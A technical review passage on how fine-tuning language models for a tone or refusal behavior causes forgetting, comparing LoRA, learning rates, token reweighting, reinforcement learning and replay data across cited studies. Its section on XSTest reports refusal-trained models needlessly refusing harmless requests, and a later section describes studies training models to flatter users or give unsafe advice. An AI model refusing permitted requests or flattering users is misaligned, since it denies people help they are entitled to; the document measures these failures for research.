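where s is the strength of the signal and σ that of the noise. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training starts with W equal to the old task's matrix. The two tasks' directions are perpendicular, so the old weights are no use for the new task and only pass noise to its output.
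2. Full fine-tuning, run until the loss stops falling, learns the new task and removes all the old weights, because removing them reduces the noise.
3. LoRA at rank r can change only r directions. If the new task needs m of them, LoRA uses m to learn it and the surplus, r − m, to delete the strongest directions of the old task.
4. Apart from a very small noise term, the loss on the old task is then at most C × (r − m) / D. C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and D is the stable rank of the old task's matrix, used here as the dimension of the old skill.

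As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the new behavior needs one direction. One old skill uses 100 equally strong directions and another uses 10. The table shows the loss on each old skill as a share of C, ignoring noise:

| LoRA rank | Surplus | Old skill with 100 directions | Old skill with 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 30% |
| 8 | 7 | 7% | 70% |
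| 64 | 63 | 63% | 100% |

If the rank is too low, LoRA cannot fully learn the new behavior. For a behavior that needs 20 equally strong directions, LoRA at rank 5 leaves at least 75% of the new task's loss. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behavior is simple and the old skill is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal and reasoning fit this description, but they did not measure the dimension of reasoning.

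The argument also depends on training to the end. In the paper's formula for gradient descent, each step multiplies the remaining error on the new task by (1 − 2ηs²) and the old weights by (1 − 2ησ²), where η is the learning rate. With s² = 1, σ² = 0.001 and η = 0.25, ten steps of full fine-tuning leave 0.1% of the error and 99.5% of the old weights, so stopping there would preserve the old skill almost perfectly.

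Real refusal training lasts only a few passes over the data, so the skill losses from full fine-tuning probably also have another cause. One possible cause is overlap between harmful requests and ordinary questions, which the theoretical model excludes by assuming perpendicular inputs. The theory gives a plausible reason to avoid using more rank than needed, but it explains the safety tax less well.

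### Refusal training on ordinary assistants

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested their theory on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an assistant without reasoning training. They expected its instruction-following skill to have a lower dimension than reasoning, and so to be easier to damage. As they predicted, LoRA no longer gave a good tradeoff between safety and other skills.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained assistants on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies, without any general data. These are their results for SFT:

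| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
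| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 6.55 | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Full | 0.00% | 3.08 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15% | 6.20 | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The Llama results are the strongest evidence for LoRA, because both methods stopped nearly all jailbreaks there. On Qwen and Mistral, LoRA preserved more skill but also blocked fewer jailbreaks, so part of its advantage may come from learning less. Mou and colleagues used a lower learning rate for full fine-tuning (10⁻⁶) than for LoRA (10⁻⁵), so too high a rate for full fine-tuning can't easily explain the Llama results.

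Llama kept most of its knowledge after full fine-tuning, though it scored only 9.3% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to pick one. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models frequently refused harmless requests. When the researchers mixed general examples into the training data, the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 63.4%, above its starting score. Formatting errors probably lowered even the starting score somewhat.

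The two studies differ in most respects that could affect the result:

| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | One, with 1.5 billion parameters | Four, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Tests of other skills | Cause and effect, reading, and inference (COPA, MultiRC, CB) | Chat, knowledge, math and code |
| Safety test | Harmful questions asked directly | Mostly jailbreak prompts |
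| Learning rate, full and LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both | 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ |

For a developer with an assistant of 7 billion parameters or more, the results from Mou and colleagues are the better guide, because they tested more models and because MT-Bench is closer to everyday instruction following than COPA, MultiRC or CB. LoRA's failure on the 1.5B model may be due to the model's size or the higher learning rate rather than the dimension of the skill. Training a small and a large assistant from the same family on the same data, at several learning rates, would show which explanation is right.

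### Do perpendicular updates explain it?

Mou and colleagues think LoRA preserves skills because its update responds to different inputs than the original weights do. For each matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with those of the original matrix. The highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were larger in most layers, so their size can't explain why they did less harm.

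The similarity would be low even for an update unrelated to the original weights, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Eight directions are also a small part of such a matrix, so the update could still interfere with the rest. In the experiments on intruder dimensions, strong new directions unlike the original ones even contributed to forgetting.

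Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to reduce the overlap by adding a penalty during training, but this made little difference. Removing the overlap after training improved AIME and GPQA scores but gave mixed results on coding, and they had to enlarge the remaining update to keep the model safe. This inconsistency suggests that overlap is not the main cause of the damage.

A more direct test is to measure how much the update changes the model's activations on ordinary requests. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreak prompts. Developers want this pattern from refusal training, whether or not the directions are perpendicular.

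Sun and colleagues instead look for conflicts during training. At each step they compute one gradient for safety, g, and one for reasoning problems, h. If g · h is negative, the safety update would make reasoning worse, so they replace g with

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

For example, if the safety gradient is g = (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient is h = (0, 1), the two conflict, and removing the part of g that opposes h gives (1, 0). This method reportedly improved safety without a loss of reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. It is guaranteed to preserve reasoning only for small steps and for the kinds of problems in the training data, so other skills could still suffer.

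### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A model can pass every reasoning test and still refuse a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer process. Xie and colleagues measured such needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are their results for s1.1-7B, in percent:

| Training data | Examples | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests not refused |
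|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

After training on ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, the model learned to refuse but also refused harmless requests. The model trained on the full set did much better on harmless requests, which Xie and colleagues attribute to examples where the model judges whether a request is harmful before it replies. But on BeaverTails, a separate safety test, the model trained on the full set still gave harmful answers 40% of the time, compared with 1.2% for DirectRefusal, so it may have done better on harmless requests simply because it refused less often.

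Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues ran a test like XSTest, so their results don't show whether LoRA reduces needless refusals. It may not, because a LoRA adapter is active on every prompt, including a harmless question that contains alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to reduce needless refusals, used rank-8 LoRA for all its safety SFT, which suggests the problem arises with LoRA too.

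Whether some refusals are correct also depends on what the developer considers harmful. One of the "harmful" questions that Huang and colleagues print is how to say an English swear word in Spanish. The DirectRefusal model's refusal counts as a success on their safety test, but a language-learning company might consider it a failure.

A developer training refusals with LoRA should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with normal answers. Useful measurements at each checkpoint are the share of harmful requests refused, the share of harmless requests answered, and the reasoning score, with refused problems counted separately from wrong answers. If the model refuses math problems, the training data should include more harmless requests. If it attempts them but gets them wrong, it is better to try a lower learning rate or training on refusals written in the model's own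 words.

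## Setting the learning rate, training length and training method

Lowering the learning rate is usually the easiest way to try to reduce forgetting, because the training examples can stay the same. Forgetting also depends on how long training lasts and whether the model learns from fixed examples or from its own answers. Most experiments on these choices trained models on medicine, shopping, math or instruction following, so they are indirect evidence about training a model to adopt a tone or a refusal pattern.

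### Step size and number of steps

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradients so that a weight moves by roughly η or less at each step. A run of 400 steps at η = 10⁻⁵ can therefore move a weight by about 0.004 at most. Most weights move less than that because successive steps partly cancel.

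By this limit, 4,000 steps at 10⁻⁶ could move the weights as far as 400 steps at 10⁻⁵. The two runs may still cause different amounts of forgetting, because a gradient is accurate only near the current weights. A large step can overshoot and disturb other skills without helping the target behavior. With smaller steps, training corrects its direction more often.

### What a lower learning rate preserved

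Lower rates did much less damage in the experiments of Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained models on MedCalc, about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions, and on ESCI, 49,000 pairs of shopping queries and products. Their general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. These are the MedCalc results for ordinary SFT, in percent:

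| Model | MedCalc, 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, 10⁻⁶ | General, 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower learning rate scored 31 points higher on the general tests and 2.4 points lower on MedCalc than those trained at the higher rate. The benefit was clearest for Gemma, which learned the target task slightly better at the lower rate and scored 41 points higher on the general tests.

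Gentle training still caused some forgetting. When Lin and colleagues averaged Gemma's gently trained weights with its starting weights, the general score was 76%, so the gentle run had probably lost about 9 points. The two Qwen models seem to have lost little.

The comparison may exaggerate the harm of the higher rate. Lin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score in each run, then tested its other skills. An earlier checkpoint at 5 × 10⁻⁶ might have reached 53% on MedCalc with less damage to other skills. The models also had only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

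Comparing LoRA with ordinary SFT at only one learning rate can mislead. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is low for LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B had a general score of 57% after LoRA and 33% after ordinary SFT. However, it scored only 17% on MedCalc after LoRA, compared with 55% after ordinary SFT. The LoRA model had hardly begun to learn, so its higher general score is not good evidence that LoRA protects other skills.

Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting. In simplified form, and under several assumptions, it is

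forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where Δ is how much better the model has become at predicting the target text, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Suppose both constants are 1 and Δ is 2. The limit is then 4 for λ = 0.5, 2.4 for λ = 0.1 and 2.04 for λ = 0.01. Smaller steps help less and less, because the first term depends only on how much the model learns. This fits the finding by Marek and colleagues that, below a certain rate, slowing down further made no difference to forgetting at a given loss.

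A second result is that the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per example to which the model assigns low probability. If a worked solution has 25 such tokens and a bare label has one, the label allows steps five times as large. Consistent with this, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶ in the ESCI runs that trained only on labels. The result may also help explain why refusals rewritten in a model's own words did less damage, since such text should contain few low-probability tokens.

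SFT can still harm a model's other skills. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general capabilities after SFT. Its math-trained model solved 65.0% of problems, up from 40.6%, but no longer followed the format specified in the prompt, so its answers would be unusable for anyone who needs that format.

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

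Lin and colleagues also changed the loss itself. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting, reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds unlikely:

L = (1/N) Σ wₜ × (−log pₜ), with wₜ = pₜ^(1/τ)

Here N is the number of tokens, pₜ is the model's probability for the correct token, and τ sets how strongly the weights depend on that probability. Lin and colleagues reset τ for each batch, using the median of the average token losses. They recalculate the weights at every step and treat them as constants when computing the gradient. They also set a minimum weight so that no token is ignored entirely.

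Suppose an example has three tokens and τ = 1, so that each weight equals the token's probability:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "dose" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| "3", a conversion factor | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The conversion factor accounts for 79% of the ordinary loss but only 25% of the weighted loss. As training makes "3" more likely, that token's weight rises, so the model learns the hard tokens gradually.

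Averaged over the three models, the scores on MedCalc and the general tests were:

| Training | MedCalc | General |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, 10⁻⁶ | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Reweighted, 10⁻⁶ | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary SFT, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Reweighted, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, reweighting saved 12 points of general capability. Models trained with ordinary SFT at the lower rate learned almost as much as the reweighted models at the higher rate and kept 19 points more general capability, so lowering the rate is the better first step. At the lower rate, reweighting gained 2.5 points on the general tests and lost 3.3 on MedCalc, possibly just because the models learned less.

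Reweighting would also slow down training on a tone or persona. Lin and colleagues found that tokens are unlikely partly because the model lacks knowledge and partly because the text's style differs from the model's own. A developer who trains a style wants the model to learn the tokens that are unlikely because of style. For example, a curt assistant assigns a low probability to "I'm so glad you asked", so reweighting would make it slower to learn a warmer tone.

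*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, to try to separate tokens the model is unsure about from tokens that contradict its confident predictions. It suppresses the gradient on the second kind. On math, medical and agent tasks, it matched ordinary SFT on the target task and caused less forgetting. It may work poorly for refusals, though, because a model that confidently predicts compliance needs those gradients to learn to refuse.

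### Learning from the model's own answers

SFT usually trains a model on answers that a person or another model wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using math, chemistry and tool-use tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between the target task and general capability. Reinforcement learning left scores on six other benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT reached similar scores on the target tasks only by losing general capability.

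Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers. The table shows changes in percentage points on the target task and on the other tasks:

| Model | Target task | Target, SFT | Target, GRPO | Others, SFT | Others, GRPO |
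|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | +25.2 | +18.4 | −27.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | +11.1 | +14.6 | −38.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | +60.4 | −36.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | +24.2 | +17.0 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | +9.4 | +8.4 | −14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | +29.2 | −29.2 | +0.3 |

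SFT taught instruction following better, but in the other four cases GRPO taught about as much or more and caused almost no forgetting. GRPO also preserved chat quality better. Before training, Llama's replies won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. After training on the puzzles, they won 42.0% with GRPO and 0.0% with SFT, which suggests that the SFT model was answering everything as if it were a puzzle.

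Both studies probably overstate the gap somewhat, because neither reported language-model SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The SFT runs in *RL's Razor* used rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, and the runs in the table used 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate at which Lin and colleagues saw heavy forgetting. In other runs, Chen and colleagues lowered the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, which reduced forgetting, but the model missed the target score even after ten passes over the data. So Lin and colleagues' finding that models learn nearly as much at a low rate doesn't hold everywhere.

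### Why a model's own answers keep it close to its start

Imagine that the support assistant can give four replies to a customer. The first column of numbers shows how likely each reply is before training. The second shows the result of keeping only its own friendly replies and learning their proportions, and the third the result of copying a very effusive model:

| Reply | Before | Own friendly replies | Copied replies |
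|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly and plain | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Friendly and chatty | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gushing | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |

Both trained models are friendly every time. To see how far each has moved, we can use the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

It is log 2.5 = 0.92 for the model that learned from its own replies and log 50 = 3.91 for the one that copied. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples in this way gives the closest distribution in which every answer earns the reward. They also prove that reinforcement learning, which repeats this filtering at each step, ends at the closest solution overall, although the proof needs conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet.

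Their experiments suggest that this distance matters for forgetting. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). In the language models, it explained 71%. The divergence in the opposite direction, used in the example above, explained 93% in the classifier. The size of the weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting, explaining only 34% to 58% of the variation.

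SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples are close to the model's own answers. For the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of fully correct labels closest to the model's own answers, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also found that the benefit of reinforcement learning didn't come from penalizing wrong answers. Reinforcement learning without penalties worked about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. SimPO has no frozen copy of the starting model in its loss, unlike DPO, which caused much less forgetting than SFT in CapTrack.

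Chen and colleagues dispute that KL divergence explains forgetting this well. Across their methods, models and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27). In one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT on instructions gave a much higher divergence than SFT on knowledge questions (47.8 versus 9.2) but a smaller loss (6.2 points versus 11.9). Longer answers could inflate the divergence on some tasks, so the measure is probably more useful for comparing runs on the same prompts than for comparing across tasks.

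The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT uses samples from the target distribution, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues simulated this difference with a probability curve that had two humps. One represented old knowledge, and the other had to move to a new target. SFT took probability away from the old hump to cover the target, while reinforcement learning moved the second hump to the target and left the first nearly intact. Reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT when the curve had only one hump, and it also began to forget when the target was far away.

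Most assistants can already write a friendly reply when asked, so training for friendliness presumably requires only a small change in behavior. A persona with an invented dialect may require a large one, and the model might never produce a sample worth rewarding.

### Using this for a tone or a refusal pattern

The rewards in these reinforcement learning studies came from answers that a program could check. Friendliness has to be scored by a judge, usually another model, which may also reward flattery or agreement. Shi and colleagues trained a model for empathy this way, and it still lost about 6 points on trivia and honesty. Training a model on its own answers can limit accidental changes, but it can't prevent changes that the reward encourages.

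Repeating SFT on fresh samples takes less compute. Chen and colleagues had the model generate answers at the start of each pass, kept the correct ones and trained on them. This matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. When they sampled answers only once, from the starting model, forgetting was still heavy, perhaps because training keeps pulling the model toward its original wordings as it moves away from them.

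For the support assistant, a developer could sample several replies per question, keep those that are both friendly and correct, train on them for one pass and sample again. If friendly replies are rare, the developer can use a system prompt to request them during sampling, then leave it out during training. The samples are then less typical of the unprompted model, so some of the protection may disappear.

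### Gentler training or weaker training

A gentler setting may preserve other skills only because it trains the behavior less. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied a related question, which is how far a behavior spreads beyond the topic of its training examples. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one topic, such as medicine, and then measured how often the behavior appeared on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed

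Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that is unsafe on 84% of medical questions is unsafe on 54% of repair questions. If gentler training lowers the first figure to 50%, the second falls to 31%.

Changing the learning rate, training length or weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step) mostly moved models along the same line relating how much they learned the behavior to how much it spread. Settings that reduced the spread did so mostly because the models learned the behavior less. LoRA rank also made little difference to the line's slope.

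The choice of layers did change the slope. In all ten pairs of topics, unsafe advice spread less when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers than when they trained the first three. For Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training all layers, typically by 0.28. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. The line is also an approximation. Its predictions for a model left out of the fit had a median R² of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

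These rates measure how far a behavior spreads, not how much skill the model loses. A model that starts giving unsafe repair advice may still know the safe procedure. For skills, the Gemma result suggests the opposite, because the lower learning rate preserved far more of them at equal target performance. A developer might therefore expect gentler training to protect arithmetic but not to stop a warm model from agreeing with its users, unless it also makes the model less warm. Nobody has tested both effects in one experiment on tone.

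### Choosing a checkpoint

The safest way to compare settings is to choose a target strength for the behavior and measure how much the model's other skills have declined when each run reaches that target.

1. Before training, set the required behavioral strength on a stated score. For example, a judge should rate 85% of replies to 300 new support questions as friendly. Include the accuracy checks that the replies must pass.

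2. Try several learning rates, each about three times the last. For full fine-tuning, 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ are reasonable, and for LoRA about ten times those values. Keep the data and batch size the same. If the data mixture changes later, repeat the search, because replay data can change which rates are safe.

3. Save a checkpoint every 50 steps or so, more often at the highest rate. Hold the learning rate constant after the first few steps. Many schedules lower it toward zero, which makes a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differ from the end of a short one.

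4. In each run, find the earliest checkpoint that reaches the required strength. With 300 questions the score has a standard error of about 2 points, so check that the next checkpoint reaches it too. Drop any run that never gets there.

5. Run the capability tests on the remaining checkpoints. Invented results might look like this:

| Learning rate | First step at 85% friendly | Math | Questions with a false belief |
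|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | −6 points | −8 points |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | −2 points | −7 points |
| 10⁻⁶ | 900 | −2 points | −7 points |

6. Choose the checkpoint with the smallest losses, and confirm it with a second training seed and new test questions. Here 3 × 10⁻⁶ is the best choice, since going slower takes three times as long and saves nothing. The loss on false beliefs hardly depends on the rate, so the developer should look for its cause in the training examples.

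## Adding general data to the training set

When a skill declines at every learning rate, the next thing to change is the training data. Developers can mix in replay data, which is general text or conversations that exercise skills missing from the behavioral examples, such as long division. The model then minimizes

L = L_behavior + λ L_replay

where λ sets how much the replay data count. The developer has to choose which data to replay, how much of it, and which loss to apply to it.

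*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces the practice of mixing in general data to 1995 work by Robins. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by mixing gradients from pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to limit drops in scores on standard language tests. Most later experiments trained models on documents, math or code, but a few trained behaviors, such as giving harmful advice.

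### Which data to replay

Developers have three main sources of replay data:

- Pretraining text, such as web pages and code, exercises a model's broad knowledge. It contains few conversations, and the companies that release models rarely publish it, so a developer usually needs a substitute.
- General instructions are public collections of requests and responses. They resemble an assistant's daily work, but another model often wrote the responses, so they also teach that model's habits. The no-tone run on old ChatGPT replies showed how much damage such text can do.
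- The starting model's own answers to ordinary prompts need only a list of prompts and some computing time before training begins. These answers include the model's mistakes, but training on them should change it very little.

A model can write the prompts as well. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) showed a base model two example tasks and had it write a new one with an answer. The most recently trained version of the model then rewrote the answer. They sorted the results into 20 clusters and kept typical examples from each to keep the replay data varied.

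They trained Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA on five language tasks in a row, with 2,000 examples per task. These are the average scores on all five tasks at the end, on a scale to 100 that measures overlap with reference answers:

| Replay data | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 |
| 1% of each earlier task's real examples | 50.2 |
| 10% of each earlier task's real examples | 50.5 |
| Self-written examples | 52.6 |
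| All five tasks trained together | 52.8 |

Just 20 examples per task (1% of 2,000) recovered most of the lost performance. Examples the model wrote itself worked slightly better than real ones. In a test on another model, Alpaca-7b, they also preserved chat quality and MMLU scores about as well as real data, or better.

### How much replay data a model needs

The most systematic measurements come from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025). They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fully fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains, including emails, Wikipedia and math problems. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning data. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, at the checkpoint that best predicted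 new text from the target domain.

The rise followed the formula

forgetting = A × Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp) × N)ᵅ + E

Here D is the number of target tokens, N is the model's size and p is the replay share. The other letters are constants that differ between domains. Forgetting increases with more target data and decreases with a larger model. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times as large. For emails B is 1,560, so a 1% replay share is equivalent to making the model 16.6 times as large.

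Using the published constants, we can work out how much of the first term remains at each replay share:

| Replay share | Emails | Wikipedia | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 87% | 18% |
| 1% | 27% | 49% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% | 24% | 1% |

Replay helped most when the model was fine-tuned on math problems, which were very unlike the pretraining text and caused heavy forgetting. The second term, E, is small and doesn't shrink with more replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to restarting training at a constant learning rate, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining.

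They recommend 1% as a rule of thumb, and at that share the models learned the target domain just as well. The amount of replay text this provides depends on the length of the run. In one of their examples, the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had read about 600,000 replay tokens. At the same share, a run on a few thousand short replies would include only a few thousand. They found that short runs need much less replay text, but that long runs with too little of it repeat the same passages until the model overfits to them. Even so, these were small base models learning to predict documents, so the 1% rule may not carry over to an assistant's conversational skills.

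A larger share of general data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other skills either. In CapTrack, half of the training data was general, and the models' other skills still declined a great deal. The type of data and the loss function therefore probably matter at least as much as the share.

Replay can also help a model learn the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to navigate websites from a limited set of demonstrations. The model scored 32.86% without replay, and mixing general instructions into the training data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. General instructions helped more than demonstrations from a different web navigation task. In small models pretrained from scratch, replay helped as much as increasing the amount of target data by a factor of up to 1.87.

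Kotha and Liang suggest that adding general data to the training set (replay) steadies the first few steps of training and reduces overfitting to a small data set. Replay helped most when the pretraining data contained little of the target material. Friendly replies are common on the web, so replay would probably help less with learning a friendly tone than with learning an invented dialect.

### Next-token loss and KL penalty

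The simplest replay loss is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the replay text. The alternative is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities on that text diverge from those of the starting model.

To see the difference, suppose that only two words can come next at some point in the replay text. The starting model gives "the" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to "the". Each loss pushes the raw score behind "the" up or down by an amount proportional to

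- 0.7 − p for the KL penalty
- t − p for the next-token loss, where t is how often the replay text really continues with "the"

In the model's own text, t is 0.7, because the model wrote "the" 70% of the time. In text from another source, t might be 0.4. The table shows the average push before training, when p is still 0.7, and after behavioral training has lowered it to 0.5:

| Loss and replay text | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 |
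|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, either text | 0 | +0.2 |
| Next-token loss, model's own text | 0 | +0.2 |
| Next-token loss, other text | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The KL penalty has no effect until the model drifts, and then it pushes the probability p back toward 0.7. Next-token loss on the model's own text does the same on average but with more noise, because even at p = 0.7 each word pushes the score by either +0.3 or −0.7. Next-token loss on the other text pulls p toward 0.4, so it changes a model that hasn't drifted and makes the drift worse in one that has.

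A KL penalty requires running the starting model on the replay text too. With LoRA this takes little extra memory, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model.

### Replay text that the model writes itself

Marek and colleagues compared these losses in several experiments. In the simplest, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It forgot none of them when it first wrote its own examples of the old tasks and trained on those examples alongside the new task.

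They then returned to the math training from their LoRA comparison. They set λ to 10, so the replay loss counted ten times as much as the math loss. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and text sampled from the model worked as well as the real pretraining text. Next-token loss on replay data did only slightly worse. In this experiment, the real replay text came from the same collection as the pretraining data, so t in the example above was already close to the model's own probability.

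The next experiment is the most relevant to assistants. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, one of common sense and one of school science. Meta hasn't published Llama's pretraining data, so they tried two replacements:

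- Substitute text came from the public pretraining data of OLMo 3, a different model.
- Self-generated text came from Llama, prompted with nothing but the token that marks the start of a document. Although it was an assistant, Llama responded with text like that of its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

With the KL penalty, both kinds of text almost completely prevented forgetting. With next-token loss, the substitute text made the model forget more than it did without any replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was learning a second new body of text on top of Verilog, much as in the third row of the table. A developer who adds a public data set to the training mixture could therefore make forgetting worse.

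The start-token method doesn't require the developer to collect any prompts. But it produces mostly documents, and the three tests don't measure whether the model still follows instructions or keeps to a rule over several turns. The experiment was also the only one with a model of a billion parameters or more. For an assistant, it seems safer to include the model's own answers to ordinary prompts, with the KL penalty computed on those answers.

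The KL penalty is also a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the full predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This loss is less noisy because the copy's probabilities for every possible next token carry more information than one sampled token.

### Model capacity and training speed

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two 6-million-parameter models on a mixture of English and Spanish, then trained both further on Spanish with a KL penalty. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In related runs, a strong penalty kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish.

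Larger models forgot less at the same pretraining loss, but adding general data (replay) reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did. Some released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a small modern assistant might have little capacity left, though learning a tone probably requires little.

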